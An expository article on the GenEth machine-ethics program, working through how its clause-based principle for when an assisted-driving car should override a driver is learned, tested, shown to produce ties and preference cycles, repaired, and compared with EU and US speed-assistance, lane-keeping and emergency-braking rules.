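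An action is then just a list of five whole numbers, in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm. For the weaving driver, taking control is (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone is (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist prefers taking control, so the program subtracts the second list from the first:

(1, 1, −1, 0, 0) − (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 2, −2, 0, 0)

The Andersons call the result a case. Each entry is a duty differential, which is the preferred action's score on one duty minus the rejected action's. Here the preferred action scores two points higher on staying in the lane and two points lower on autonomy. Swapping the actions reverses every sign and gives (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), an example of a preference that the principle must not support.

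| Case | Situation | Take control | Leave the driver alone | Verdict | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object ahead; driver moves into another lane, which is clear | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave alone | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | Driver goes in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | Driver speeds with a passenger; the navigation is set for a hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave alone | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
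| 4 | Driver, alone in the car, starts to brake for a bale of hay; a vehicle close behind would run into the car; no room to change lanes | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | Driver far exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | Person ahead, no room to change lanes, driver has not begun to brake | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

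In Case 4, both options have negative collision scores because the car will collide with something either way. Taking control presumably means easing off the brake and running into the hay, because otherwise a van would hit the car from behind.

Subtracting one action's scores from the other's discards information. In case 1 both actions avoid the object and leave the lane, so those scores cancel and only autonomy remains. That is reasonable, since features that the two actions share can't help anyone choose between them. But if everything else is equal, a situation in which both actions would seriously hurt someone produces the same differentials as one in which neither would. An ethicist who thought autonomy mattered less when people were bound to get hurt could not express that in these numbers.

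### Learning from the first two cases

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit true and false examples of a relation. The 2020 survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* groups it with the programs MedEthEx and EthEl, which use the same technique to learn when one action is preferable to another. The rules must be complete, accepting every genuine case, and consistent, accepting no case with the preference reversed.

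A GenEth principle consists of one or more clauses, each of which sets a minimum differential for every duty. To compare action *a* with action *b*, the program subtracts *b*'s score on each duty from *a*'s to get the differential for that duty. Action *a* counts as preferable to *b* if the differentials meet all the minimums in at least one clause. In symbols, p(a, b) is true when there is some clause j such that Δdᵢ ≥ vᵢⱼ for every duty i, where Δdᵢ is the differential for duty i and vᵢⱼ is clause j's minimum for it.

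The ethicist enters case 1 with three features: collision, lane and autonomy. Scores run from −1 to 1, so differentials run from −2 to 2.

1. The program begins with the clause (−2, −2, −2). No differential can be lower than that, so the clause accepts everything, and each action counts as preferable to the other.
2. The genuine case is (0, 0, 2). The program reverses it to get (0, 0, −2), which the clause must exclude.
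3. The program raises the minimums step by step. A minimum of −1 for collision or lane changes nothing, because the reversed case has 0 on both. A minimum of −1 for autonomy excludes it, since −2 is lower than −1, and the genuine case still passes.

After one case, the principle is (−2, −2, −1). A minimum of −2 has no effect, so this amounts to Δautonomy ≥ −1, and the car would never take over from anyone.

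Case 2 is (0, 2, −2), and its reversal is (0, −2, 2). The program goes back to (−2, −2, −2) and now has two reversed cases to exclude. Raising the autonomy minimum to −1 excludes the reversal of case 1, as before. It doesn't exclude the reversal of case 2, which has an autonomy value of 2, but raising the lane minimum to −1 does. The resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), rejects both reversals and still accepts case 1. But it also rejects case 2 itself, because the preferred action lowers the driver's autonomy by two points.

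So the program keeps that clause and starts another at (−2, −2, −2), this time looking for one that accepts case 2. A lane minimum of 0 is not enough, because the reversal of case 1 has exactly 0 on the lane. A minimum of 1 excludes both reversals and lets case 2 through. The principle now has two clauses:

- Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1, or
- Δlane ≥ 1.

The principle needs the "or" because a single clause that accepted both cases would also accept the reversal of case 1. To accept both cases, the clause's minimum for each duty could be no higher than the lower of their two values, so the minimums would be at most 0, 0 and −2. The reversal of case 1 has exactly those values.

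The program is designed to stop as soon as it has excluded the reversed cases. Anderson and Anderson explain why in their earlier paper on the program, using an example with one duty and a differential of 2. The rule "the differential must be 2" would fit the example but be useless for anything else. With a minimum of −1, the principle also covers a case where the differential is 1. But a differential of 0 passes too, so each of two equal actions is preferable to the other. In that example the Andersons count ties as further cases to exclude and raise the minimum to 1. The driving principle still allows ties, so two actions with identical scores each pass against the other.

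### Contradictions, new features and wider scales

The program starts with no list of driving features and no fixed scale for scoring them. The list and the scale grow as cases come in, often to resolve contradictions. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program prompts the ethicist for a correction. The ethicist can change one verdict, name a feature present in only one of the cases, or widen the scale so that one case has more of some feature than the other.

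The hospital trip shows why a new feature may be necessary. Suppose the ethicist had scored it on autonomy and speed alone, so that the differentials in favour of leaving the driver alone were 2 for autonomy and −2 for speed. For an ordinary speeding driver whom the car ought to stop, the differentials in favour of taking control would be −2 and 2. These are the hospital differentials with their signs reversed, so no principle could fit both verdicts. The sick passenger distinguishes the two cases, and the ethicist has to add harm to persons as a feature.

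A driver slightly over the limit and one far over it might pose the other kind of problem. If the car should stop only the second, a scale from −1 to 1 is too coarse to separate them and could be widened to run from −2 to 2. Anderson and Anderson's own examples of contradictions involve a robot that reminds patients to take medicine. They had to widen the scale to represent a large benefit and add a feature to handle an unresponsive patient.

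The program requires anyone who judges two similar cases differently to name the difference, which is probably the most useful thing it does for an ethicist. But the named difference may not justify the different verdicts. Adding enough new features makes almost any set of verdicts consistent, including a biased set, and the program cannot distinguish a feature that is morally relevant from one that merely excuses a verdict.

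Case 3 adds speed and harm to the list of features but does not change the principle, because the first of its two clauses already accepts the case on grounds of autonomy. At this stage the car would leave the driver speeding to a hospital alone for the wrong reason, since it would leave any speeding driver alone.

Case 4 widens the scales for collision and harm to run from −2 to 2, and their differentials from −4 to 4. Its reversal is (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), which the old first clause would accept because the driver keeps the lane and his autonomy. The program adds a minimum of −3 for harm, just enough to exclude it. Case 4 itself needs another clause, Δcollision ≥ 1. The principle after four cases is:

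- Δlane ≥ 1, or
- Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −3, or
- Δcollision ≥ 1.

This principle gets case 6 badly wrong, because the car would let the driver hit the pedestrian. Leaving the driver alone has a harm differential of −2, which is above −3, so the middle clause accepts it, and no clause accepts taking control. The car would also let the driver in case 5 speed. The program had raised the harm minimum only as far as the hay bale case required, and the ethicist had not yet given it a case in which a smaller difference still mattered. The principle's caution therefore depends on how close the ethicist's cases are to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions.

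### The five-clause principle

From all six cases, Anderson and Anderson obtain the following principle. The clauses are in their printed order.

| Clause | In symbols | An action is preferable if it ... | Genuine cases it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Δlane ≥ 1 | does better at staying in lane | 2 |
| 2 | Δcollision ≥ 1 | does better at preventing a collision | 4 |
| 3 | Δharm ≥ 1 | does better at preventing imminent harm to persons | 3, 4, 6 |
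| 4 | Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | does better at keeping within the speed limit and is at most one point worse on harm | 5 |
| 5 | Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | is at most one point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm | 1 |

(Anderson and Anderson match case 1 with clause 4 and case 5 with clause 5, apparently from a graph that has the last two clauses the other way round. Case 1 can't satisfy the printed clause 4, because its speed differential is 0.)

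All six cases satisfy the principle, and none of their reversals do. Case 5, for example, has a speed differential of 4 and no difference in harm, which satisfies clause 4. Its reversal, leaving the driver to speed, has a speed differential of −4 and fails clause 5. In the hospital trip, taking control is better on speed but two points worse on harm, so it fails clause 4, while leaving the driver alone satisfies clause 3.

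Anderson and Anderson's informal summary of the principle is that staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. The summary leaves out clause 5, the only clause that mentions the driver's autonomy. In all six cases, taking control is two points worse on autonomy, so clause 5 can only favour leaving the driver alone. It does so unless leaving the driver alone is at least two points worse on lane, speed or harm. Clause 5 is therefore a default in favour of the driver, and only clauses 1 to 4 can favour taking control.

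Some details of the principle depend more on the search than on the ethicist's verdicts. Clause 2 is not needed to match the six verdicts, since clause 3 also accepts case 4. In clause 5, a speed minimum of −3 would have excluded all the reversed cases, as the printed −1 does. Another principle could therefore match every verdict and still treat a new case differently. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

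### Clauses or weights

A simpler design would give each duty a weight, multiply each differential by its weight and add up the results. An action would be preferable if its total were positive. Anderson and Anderson reject this design, writing that they had already proved that such weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. That proof, in their 2006 paper on MedEthEx, comes from medical dilemmas. Anderson and colleagues also argued in 2006 that nobody knew in advance whether the duties formed an order of any familiar kind, and that logical clauses leave more possibilities open.

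The driving verdicts, however, do fit a set of weights. If collision, autonomy and speed each have a weight of 1, and lane and harm each have a weight of 2, the totals for the six cases are 2, 2, 4, 7, 2 and 2. All are positive, so the ethicist's preferred action has the higher weighted sum in every case. These six cases therefore do not require clauses, whatever the proof established about medicine.

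The weights also give a partial answer to how much the driver's autonomy should count. Call the weights *c* for collision, *l* for lane, *a* for autonomy, *s* for speed and *h* for harm. Apart from case 4, the verdicts translate into short inequalities:

- Case 1: a > 0
- Case 2: l > a
- Case 3: a + h > s
- Case 5: 2s > a
- Case 6: h > a

Case 4 requires c + 4h > 2a, which follows from h > a as long as collision does not have a negative weight. So a point of autonomy has a positive weight, but it weighs less than a point of lane keeping or of harm, and less than two points of speed. Many different weights fit within those limits, and the verdicts barely constrain the weight of collision.

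Clauses can still express things that weights can't. With weights, a large enough improvement in speed will make up for any loss on harm. Under clause 4, no improvement in speed can make up for an action being two or more points worse on harm. Many people think about harm this way, and an ethicist with more driving cases might well produce a set that no weights fit. Those cases would support using clauses, but the Andersons have not published such an argument for driving.

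Their other argument is that engineers can explain the car's decisions. When the car brakes for a pedestrian the driver has not noticed, an engineer can trace the decision to clause 3, and from there to case 6 and whoever judged it. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth can explain a choice by showing how the two options compared on each feature and which part of the principle settled it. That gives a crash investigator much more than most driving software does. But the explanation goes back only as far as the scores, so it would not show that the camera system had misclassified a pedestrian as a shadow.

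Anderson and Anderson also compare clauses with two other techniques. Support vector machines, a statistical method that can handle non-linear patterns, produce models with almost no explanatory power, and statistical methods in general need more examples than ethicists are likely to agree on. Decision trees are readable, but a tree built from the same driving cases covered fewer new cases than the clauses did and was less clear. These objections to the two techniques are fair, but they are weaker against a weighted sum with five terms, which can be explained in one line, such as "harm contributed 4 and autonomy took away 2, so the car braked." The sum does not, however, link a particular decision to a particular precedent.

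### Later versions of the method

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), Anderson and Anderson used the same six driving cases and five clauses. Their project site, Machine Ethics, lists GenEth as also published in the journal *Paladyn*, followed by projects on explanation, public opinion and computational ethics. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), Beishui Liao and the Andersons treat a machine that sorts its actions by such a principle as a distinct type of agent, and they still require ethicists to agree on the features, the scores and the verdict.

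Two years later, *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) loosened the requirement that ethicists agree. It lets experts choose the features and citizens break the tie when the experts cannot reach a consensus. In 2014 the Andersons had advised that the machine should not decide in such cases. The new position suits driverless cars better because they have to do something, but it gives up the claim that ethicists agree on every verdict behind the principle.

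To try out the method, Awad and colleagues took 16 crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey, with about 15,500 responses from some 1,200 people, and treated the majority's choice in each as the verdict. The features included the number of people spared, their sex, whether they were children, and whether they were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues sum up the majority's policy as sparing people who cross legally over people who don't.

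The learned principle has two clauses, which set minimums for legal crossing and for the numbers of women, men and young people spared. Yet in all 16 verdicts the preferred action is three points better on legality, so the single clause Δlegal ≥ −2 would accept every verdict and exclude every reversal. The extra minimums come from the order in which the program raises its bounds, and they can change the outcome. For example, an action that was three points better on legality, four points worse on women spared and equal on everything else would fail both clauses. Rule 9 of the German commission forbids distinctions by sex, but the program put one into a car's rules though no respondent had asked for it. To prevent this, somebody has to read the clauses before they go into a car and look for a shorter set that fits the same verdicts, which takes little effort.

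Awad and colleagues also try the opposite search, which they consider better for stating a policy in plain terms. It starts with a clause so strict that no case passes and lowers the minimums until all the genuine cases do. The resulting single clause accepts a reversed case in their own data, although they state that it cannot. Its minimums are (−1, −4, −1, −3, −4, 0), and the reversal of their first dilemma, (−1, 2, −1, −3, −4, 0), meets them all. The driving principle, at least, needs its separate clauses, because the same search on the six driving cases would give (0, 0, −2, −2, 0), a clause that accepts the reversal of case 1 and so approves of taking the wheel from a driver who is steering safely round an object.

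## Testing the derived principle on new cases

A principle that matches six verdicts may still give the wrong answer in a seventh case. Anderson and Anderson tested theirs by comparing the program's answers with those of ethicists. Anyone who has the printed clauses can also test the principle with arithmetic, and it does much worse on that test.

### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's, instead of asking whether the machine is intelligent. Anderson and Anderson adapted this into an Ethical Turing Test, in which an ethicist and the program face the same dilemmas and each picks the ethically preferable action. The program passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, though the Andersons set no pass mark.

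The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, deciding whether to press a patient who has refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists, including the project's own, answered them and agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88%). The project's ethicist agreed every time, and the other four disagreed three, three, four and seven times. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers (85%), still well above the roughly 50% expected from choosing at random between two actions.

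The Andersons also report that a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, which they take as a sign of consensus. But the 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 questions, with at most two on each, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. On those six, the four outside ethicists split evenly, and the majority depended on the project's own ethicist.

Of the 28 questions, 17 came from the cases that GenEth had learned from, so the program is bound to answer them as the project's ethicist did. Agreement on these shows that other ethicists share that person's judgement, which the derivation had assumed. Only the other 11 questions test whether the principles work beyond their training cases.

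Eight questions concerned driving, and six of those were the training cases. The two new ones are close to cases GenEth had already learned from. In the first, the driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit, which is a milder version of case 5. If mild speeding scores half as much as the serious speeding in that case, the principle has the car take over, which some ethicists might find intrusive. In the second, a driver alone in the car starts to brake for a bale of hay, with no mention of a vehicle close behind. If both actions avoid the hay, this question has the same differentials as case 1, where only the driver's autonomy is at stake.

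Two questions are very little evidence of how well the principle generalises, however many ethicists answer them. A principle that was wrong in half of all new situations would still have a one-in-four chance of being right on both.

The Andersons expect a better score if they reword the questions to make the ethical features more prominent. That might remove some misunderstandings, but it would also make the test easier, because noticing the relevant features is part of the judgement. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with language models. The models did well on standard scenarios, where the relevant features are already picked out. When those features were mixed with irrelevant details, as they are for a car on a real road, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying them.

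### Objections to moral Turing tests

In the best-known criticism, *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that imitation is the wrong basis for judging an autonomous system. A machine could pass the test through deception or despite poor reasoning, and a machine that matched people might behave worse than it could. They prefer verification, in which designers represent the system's norms explicitly and check that its decisions follow from them.

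Part of this criticism does not apply to the Andersons' test, in which nobody has to guess which answers came from a machine. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) did set people that task in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4, without revealing the source. The participants rated the model's reasoning higher on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness, but could still tell which evaluations were the machine's. Imitation and perceived quality therefore need separate tests, and the Andersons were right to leave imitation out of theirs.

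LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, raises another objection that applies to them more directly. The paper compares dilemma tests with benchmarks in image recognition. A program that labels photographs can be right or wrong about what is in them, whereas a program that scores well on the Moral Machine survey has only matched the respondents' average opinion, which is different from deciding ethically. Using ethicists' answers instead of the public's may give a better standard, but the 88% figure still measures agreement with five people.

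Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that such tests examine a machine's statements about morality and ignore its actions. The two can differ widely in a car, because a principle that does well on a questionnaire can still fail on the road if the sensors supply the wrong scores.

In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Bohn argues that passing a behavioural test is enough to show that an artificial intelligence acts morally. Diane Proudfoot published a response the same year, and Bohn replied in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). Their dispute is about whether a machine can act morally at all. Rule-writers don't have to settle that question, but they still need to know what the car will do in situations the test didn't cover.

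Dilemmas will probably stay in use for lack of anything better. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) found that they were the most popular way to evaluate ethical machines, whatever the method or moral theory, and that nobody had proposed an objective alternative. Verification is sometimes possible, though. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses the Ethical Turing Test alongside work by Dennis and colleagues, who wrote a robot's ethical rules in a language that a model checker can analyse. This program searches a system's possible behaviours for any that break a stated requirement.

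GenEth's principle is easy to test on new cases because its clauses are explicit and its scores are small whole numbers. The Andersons did not publish the checks below, but readers can do them with only the printed principle and some subtraction.

### A pedestrian and a clear lane

A pedestrian steps into the road, and the driver swerves into the next lane, which is clear. The car can take control and hold its lane, or it can leave the driver alone. In the usual order (collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm), reasonable scores are:

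- Hold the lane: (−1, 1, −1, 0, −1)
- Leave the driver alone: (1, −1, 1, 0, 1)

Subtracting the second list from the first gives (−2, 2, −2, 0, −2). The lane differential is 2, and clause 1 requires only that it be at least 1, so holding the lane counts as preferable. Subtracting the first list from the second gives (2, −2, 2, 0, 2). These differentials satisfy clause 2 on collision and clause 3 on harm, so leaving the driver alone also counts as preferable.

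This two-way answer would still be wrong if read as a tie, which is how the Andersons read GenEth's all-accepting starting clause, because hitting a pedestrian and missing her are not equally acceptable. In their 2015 paper, they allow the system to choose any action from the top-ranked group, so a tie could let the car override the driver and steer back into the pedestrian's path.

A similar problem arises when a driver is about to hit an empty parked car. Taking control scores (1, 0, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (−1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Clause 2 favours taking control because it prevents the collision. Clause 5, the default in favour of the driver, supports leaving the driver alone because the clause sets no minimum for collision.

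In the take-over dilemma the autonomy differential is fixed, and the scales for the other four duties allow 3,645 combinations of differentials. Under the principle, only one action is preferable to the other in 1,070 of them, or 29%. In the rest, each action counts as preferable to the other, so the six cases left most combinations undecided. Many of the 3,645 combinations would seldom occur on a road, so 29% does not predict how often the car would reach a clear decision.

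### A cycle of preferences

A car with more than two options has to sort them, and Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define a transitive relation for this purpose. The driving principle does not define one. Three options are enough to show it:

- *a* = (0, 0, 0, 0, −1): carry on and clip the pedestrian
- *b* = (0, −1, 0, 0, 2): cross the lane marking and give her plenty of room
- *c* = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1): brake in lane and stop just short of her

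| Comparison | Differentials | Clauses that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | (0, 1, 0, 0, −3) | 1 (lane) |
| *b* over *c* | (0, −1, 0, 0, 1) | 3 (harm), 5 (default) |
| *c* over *a* | (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) | 3 (harm), 5 (default) |
| *a* over *c* | (0, 0, 0, 0, −2) | None |

So *a* beats *b* on lane keeping, *b* beats *c* on harm, and *c* beats *a* on harm. If the relation were transitive, *a* would have to beat *c*, but *a* does not beat *c* under any clause. Treating two-way answers as ties does not make the relation transitive, because *a* would tie with *b*, and *b* with *c*, while *c* would still be strictly better than *a*.

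The car's action may then depend on the order in which the software lists its options. A simple routine might keep the best option so far and replace it whenever the next one counts as preferable. Given the order *a*, *b*, *c*, it ends with *c*, and the car brakes. Given *c*, *b*, *a*, it replaces *c* with *b* because *b* is better on harm, then *b* with *a* because *a* is better on lane keeping, and the car clips the pedestrian. The Andersons built GenEth in Common Lisp, a programming language whose standard sorting function has the same weakness and would show an engineer no error message. According to LispWorks' *Common Lisp HyperSpec*, if the comparison does not give a consistent ordering, the function still finishes and loses no items, but it scrambles them unpredictably.

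### The missing case and the repair

The fault comes from the choice of training cases. The actions differ on lane keeping only in case 2, the weaving driver, where nobody is at risk. GenEth tightens a clause only when it has to exclude a reversed case, and no training case set lane keeping against harm. The hospital trip did set speed against harm, so clause 4 includes a minimum for harm.

The lane clause can have the same condition:

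Δlane ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1

All six verdicts still satisfy the principle. Only case 2 relied on the lane clause, and it meets the new condition because its harm differential is 0. The other five satisfy clauses that have not changed. The new condition only makes the principle stricter, so no reversed case can newly satisfy it.

Holding the lane in front of the pedestrian now fails because it is two points worse on harm, and only leaving the driver alone passes. In the three-way choice, *a* no longer beats *b*, so *b* and *c* tie for first and *a* comes last, whatever the order of the list.

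An ethicist could teach GenEth this condition instead of writing it in by hand, but the choice of case matters. The swerve round the pedestrian would teach it only by chance, because the program could instead exclude the wrong answer by adding a minimum for collision to the lane clause. A better case is a driver who crosses the line so that the car's draught does not knock down a cyclist. Neither choice would cause a collision, the driver's choice is better on harm, and the differentials are (0, −2, 2, 0, 2). To exclude the reversal without losing case 2, the program has to add a minimum for harm to the lane clause.

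Either way, the repair in effect ranks harm above lane keeping, because no improvement in lane position can now make up for an action being two or more points worse on harm. That seems right for a mainly protective rule, but it is an ethical judgement that none of the six verdicts contains. Someone has to make that judgement openly, and it would be worrying if an engineer made it while fixing a bug.

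The repair is also incomplete. It raises the share of one-way answers in the take-over dilemma from 29% to 44%, but the parked car still gets a two-way answer. Even lane keeping and harm can still form a cycle, because the new condition allows a loss of one point and such losses add up. For example, (0, 1, 0, 0, −2), (0, 0, 0, 0, −1) and (0, −1, 0, 0, 0) form a cycle. The first beats the second on lane keeping despite being one point worse on harm, and the second beats the third in the same way. The third beats the first on harm by two points, and the lane clause can no longer reverse that.

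A complete ranking would remove every cycle. One such ranking compares actions first on harm, then on collision, lane, speed and autonomy, going down the list only to break ties, and it also fits all six verdicts. The weights that fit the six verdicts would remove every cycle too, since sorting actions by a single total cannot produce one. Those weights also give the right answer for the pedestrian, by a margin of 4. The clauses gained flexibility by giving up the guarantee that no cycles occur.

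### A procedure for testing a set of rules

The same checks work for any set of rules that compares actions by scores. The first two don't require an ethicist, so they are the easiest to start with. Researchers who study language models have begun to look for tests of this kind. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), for example, proposes measuring a model's moral competence by structural conditions rather than by comparison with people.

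1. **Opposed pairs.** List every pair of duties and write a situation for each in which one action does better on the first duty and the other does better on the second. Run the comparison in both directions and look for two-way answers. Five duties make ten pairs, and the Andersons' cases cover only five of them. The missing pairs are lane against harm, lane against speed, and collision against each of lane, speed and harm.
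2. **Cycles.** Generate every possible action and test every set of three. The Andersons' scales allow 1,125 different actions and about 237 million sets of three, which an ordinary computer can work through in minutes. With finer scales, a large random sample will find most of the common faults. Each cycle points to a trade-off that the rules leave unsettled, and somebody has to settle it before the car is on the road.
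3. **Unseen cases.** Ask someone who has not read the rules to write new situations, with irrelevant details left in, and keep them out of the derivation. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports a call by Haas and colleagues for adversarial tests, which try to prove a system's moral reasoning wrong, and the same attitude is useful here. The number of cases matters as well. It takes about 60 correct answers in a row, on situations typical of real driving, to be 95% confident that the rules go wrong less than 5% of the time.
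4. **Independent judges.** Recruit judges from outside the project, and have them score the features as well as choose the action, before they see the program's answer. A disagreement about scores calls for better definitions or sensors, while a disagreement about the verdict may call for a new clause. Report the results on unseen cases separately from those on training cases. When the judges split evenly, the Andersons' own rule that a machine should not decide where ethicists disagree means that the case has no correct answer to score, and the project's ethicist should not break the tie.

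## When the car may overrule the driver

New cars can already brake, steer and push back on the accelerator against the driver's wishes, so regulators have had to decide how much each system may override the driver. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, emergency lane keeping and automatic emergency braking. The United States has a comparable standard only for emergency braking. These rules let the driver overrule the car more often than GenEth's ethicist did, most clearly when the driver is far over the speed limit.

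### Speed assistance

Speed assistance works out the speed limit from road signs, digital maps or both. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires it either to warn a driver who exceeds the limit or to hold the car's speed down, and lets the carmaker choose which. The system must work at 20 km/h and above.

A warning usually begins with a flashing light, within 1.5 seconds. If the driver keeps speeding, a sound follows, or the accelerator pedal vibrates or stiffens. This happens after six seconds just above the limit, five seconds at 10% over, four at 20% over and three at 30% over or more. To limit annoyance, the sound must stop within five seconds and the pedal signal within twelve. (A carmaker may instead rely on a stiffer pedal alone, which starts within 1.5 seconds and lasts for up to 20.)

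Suppose a driver holds 180 km/h where the limit is 120. The sound starts after three seconds and stops at most five seconds later, by which time the car has travelled 400 metres. The light flashes for at least another five seconds. If the driver keeps to that speed, the car does not have to warn again until the limit drops.

A system that holds the speed down does so by cutting engine power, and in cars and vans it may also brake gently. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Carmakers may not require drivers to floor the pedal to do this, although a driver may choose that stricter setting. After an override, the system stays suspended until the car slows to the limit, the driver lifts off the pedal for more than six seconds, or the limit drops. The driver can also switch off either kind of system, and it comes back on the next time the car starts. *Intelligent Speed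 Assistance specifications officially published*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, describes the systems that cut engine power as the most effective and the most appreciated.

The law therefore lets a driver overrule the car even when greatly speeding. The warning comes sooner at higher speeds, but the driver can override the car as freely as at lower speeds. GenEth's ethicist would have had the car take control unless there was an emergency.

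The EU rules have an advantage on the hospital trip because the driver does not have to give the car a reason for speeding. The Andersons' car recognises the emergency because the driver has set a hospital as the destination, and many drivers in a panic would not stop to do that. Under the EU rules, the driver presses the accelerator harder and the car speeds up, which suits the parent of a sick child and the reckless driver equally well. Nobody is likely to check the reason afterwards either, because the system is not allowed to keep records of particular speeding incidents beyond what it needs to work or what other vehicle laws require.

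Errors in reading the limit are another reason to let the driver override the system. A system passes its road test if it has the right limit for 90% of the distance driven, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. It doesn't have to allow for limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or a trailer. If a car on a motorway read a 30 km/h sign on a slip road and the driver couldn't override it, the traffic behind would be in danger.

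### Lane keeping

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) requires a car to warn its driver when it drifts out of its lane at between 65 and 130 km/h. Between 70 and 130 km/h, the car must also correct a drift across a solid line, by steering or by braking individual wheels, before it is more than 30 centimetres past it. The requirement covers slow drifts on straight, flat, dry roads. A car drifting at half a metre per second, the fastest sideways speed in the tests, covers those 30 centimetres in 0.6 seconds.

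At a dashed line, the car only has to warn the driver. Drivers may lawfully cross dashed lines, and the Commission considered it particularly hard for current technology to tell whether they are doing so intentionally. It also worried that needless corrections would lead drivers to switch the system off.

The driver must be able to override a correction with no more than 50 newtons of force at the steering wheel, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Carmakers must also design the system not to interfere with manoeuvres the driver intends, and explain to the approval authority how it recognises them. Any off switch must require at least two deliberate actions, such as pressing and holding a button, and the system must come back on the next time the car starts. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, likewise lets the driver override any steering assistance by a deliberate action.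 GlobalAutoRegs' *Emergency Lane Keeping Systems (ELKS)* (2025) reports that the EU lane-keeping rules were adopted as a UN regulation, No. 178.

One provision of the regulation closely fits the Andersons' weaving driver. If the system has to correct the car twice within three minutes and the driver does not steer, an alarm sounds. From the third correction onwards, each alarm lasts at least ten seconds longer than the one before. The car keeps correcting its course and sounding the alarm, but it does not take over the driving. It does not have to make these corrections on a road with only dashed lines.

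### Emergency braking

Emergency braking gives the driver much less control. The US standard, FMVSS 127, is published in the online federal code (eCFR) as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. It requires a car to give an audible and visual warning and then brake by itself when it is about to hit a vehicle ahead, at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h, or a pedestrian, at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. In its 2024 rule, the US regulator NHTSA explained that the system brakes if the driver has not done so, or adds force if the driver is braking too weakly. In the tests, the car must avoid contact. With a stopped car ahead, it must do this from up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes.

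American carmakers are not allowed to give drivers an off switch for automatic braking, except in police vehicles. The system may turn itself off in a few situations, such as when the driver selects a towing mode. The requirements contain no clause on whether a driver may override the brakes. The tests don't settle this either, because the tester releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning (unless cruise control is on), while a determined driver might keep pressing it.

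In Europe the matching text is UN Regulation 152. It covers cars ahead from 10 to 60 km/h and pedestrians from 20 to 60 km/h, and it lets the driver interrupt the braking by a positive action, such as flooring the accelerator. A 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* would require a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or when the braking starts if there is less time. It also specifies a braking demand of at least 5 metres per second squared, enough to stop a car from 50 km/h in about 19 metres. Another proposal in GlobalAutoRegs would require at least two deliberate actions to switch off stability control, which keeps a car from skidding, if doing so also disables emergency braking.

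A car at 50 km/h covers 11 metres in 0.8 seconds. In that time an alert driver can start braking, but nobody could weigh up the situation and instruct the car. The driver's authority over emergency braking therefore depends mostly on having looked at the road beforehand.

### The ethicist's verdicts beside the law

| Case | Ethicist's verdict | What the regulations provide | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
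| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to get round an object | Leave alone | No required correction at a dashed line; light steering force overrides one at a solid line | Yes |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | Warnings, brief corrections at solid lines and longer and longer alarms; driver can override | Partly |
| 3. Driver speeds to hospital with a passenger | Leave alone | Driver can ignore the warning, press through the limiter or switch the system off | Yes |
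| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | No duty to ease the brakes; emergency braking may add force | No |
| 5. Driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | Same as case 3 | No |
| 6. Driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead | Take control | Car brakes by itself, within its speed range | Yes |

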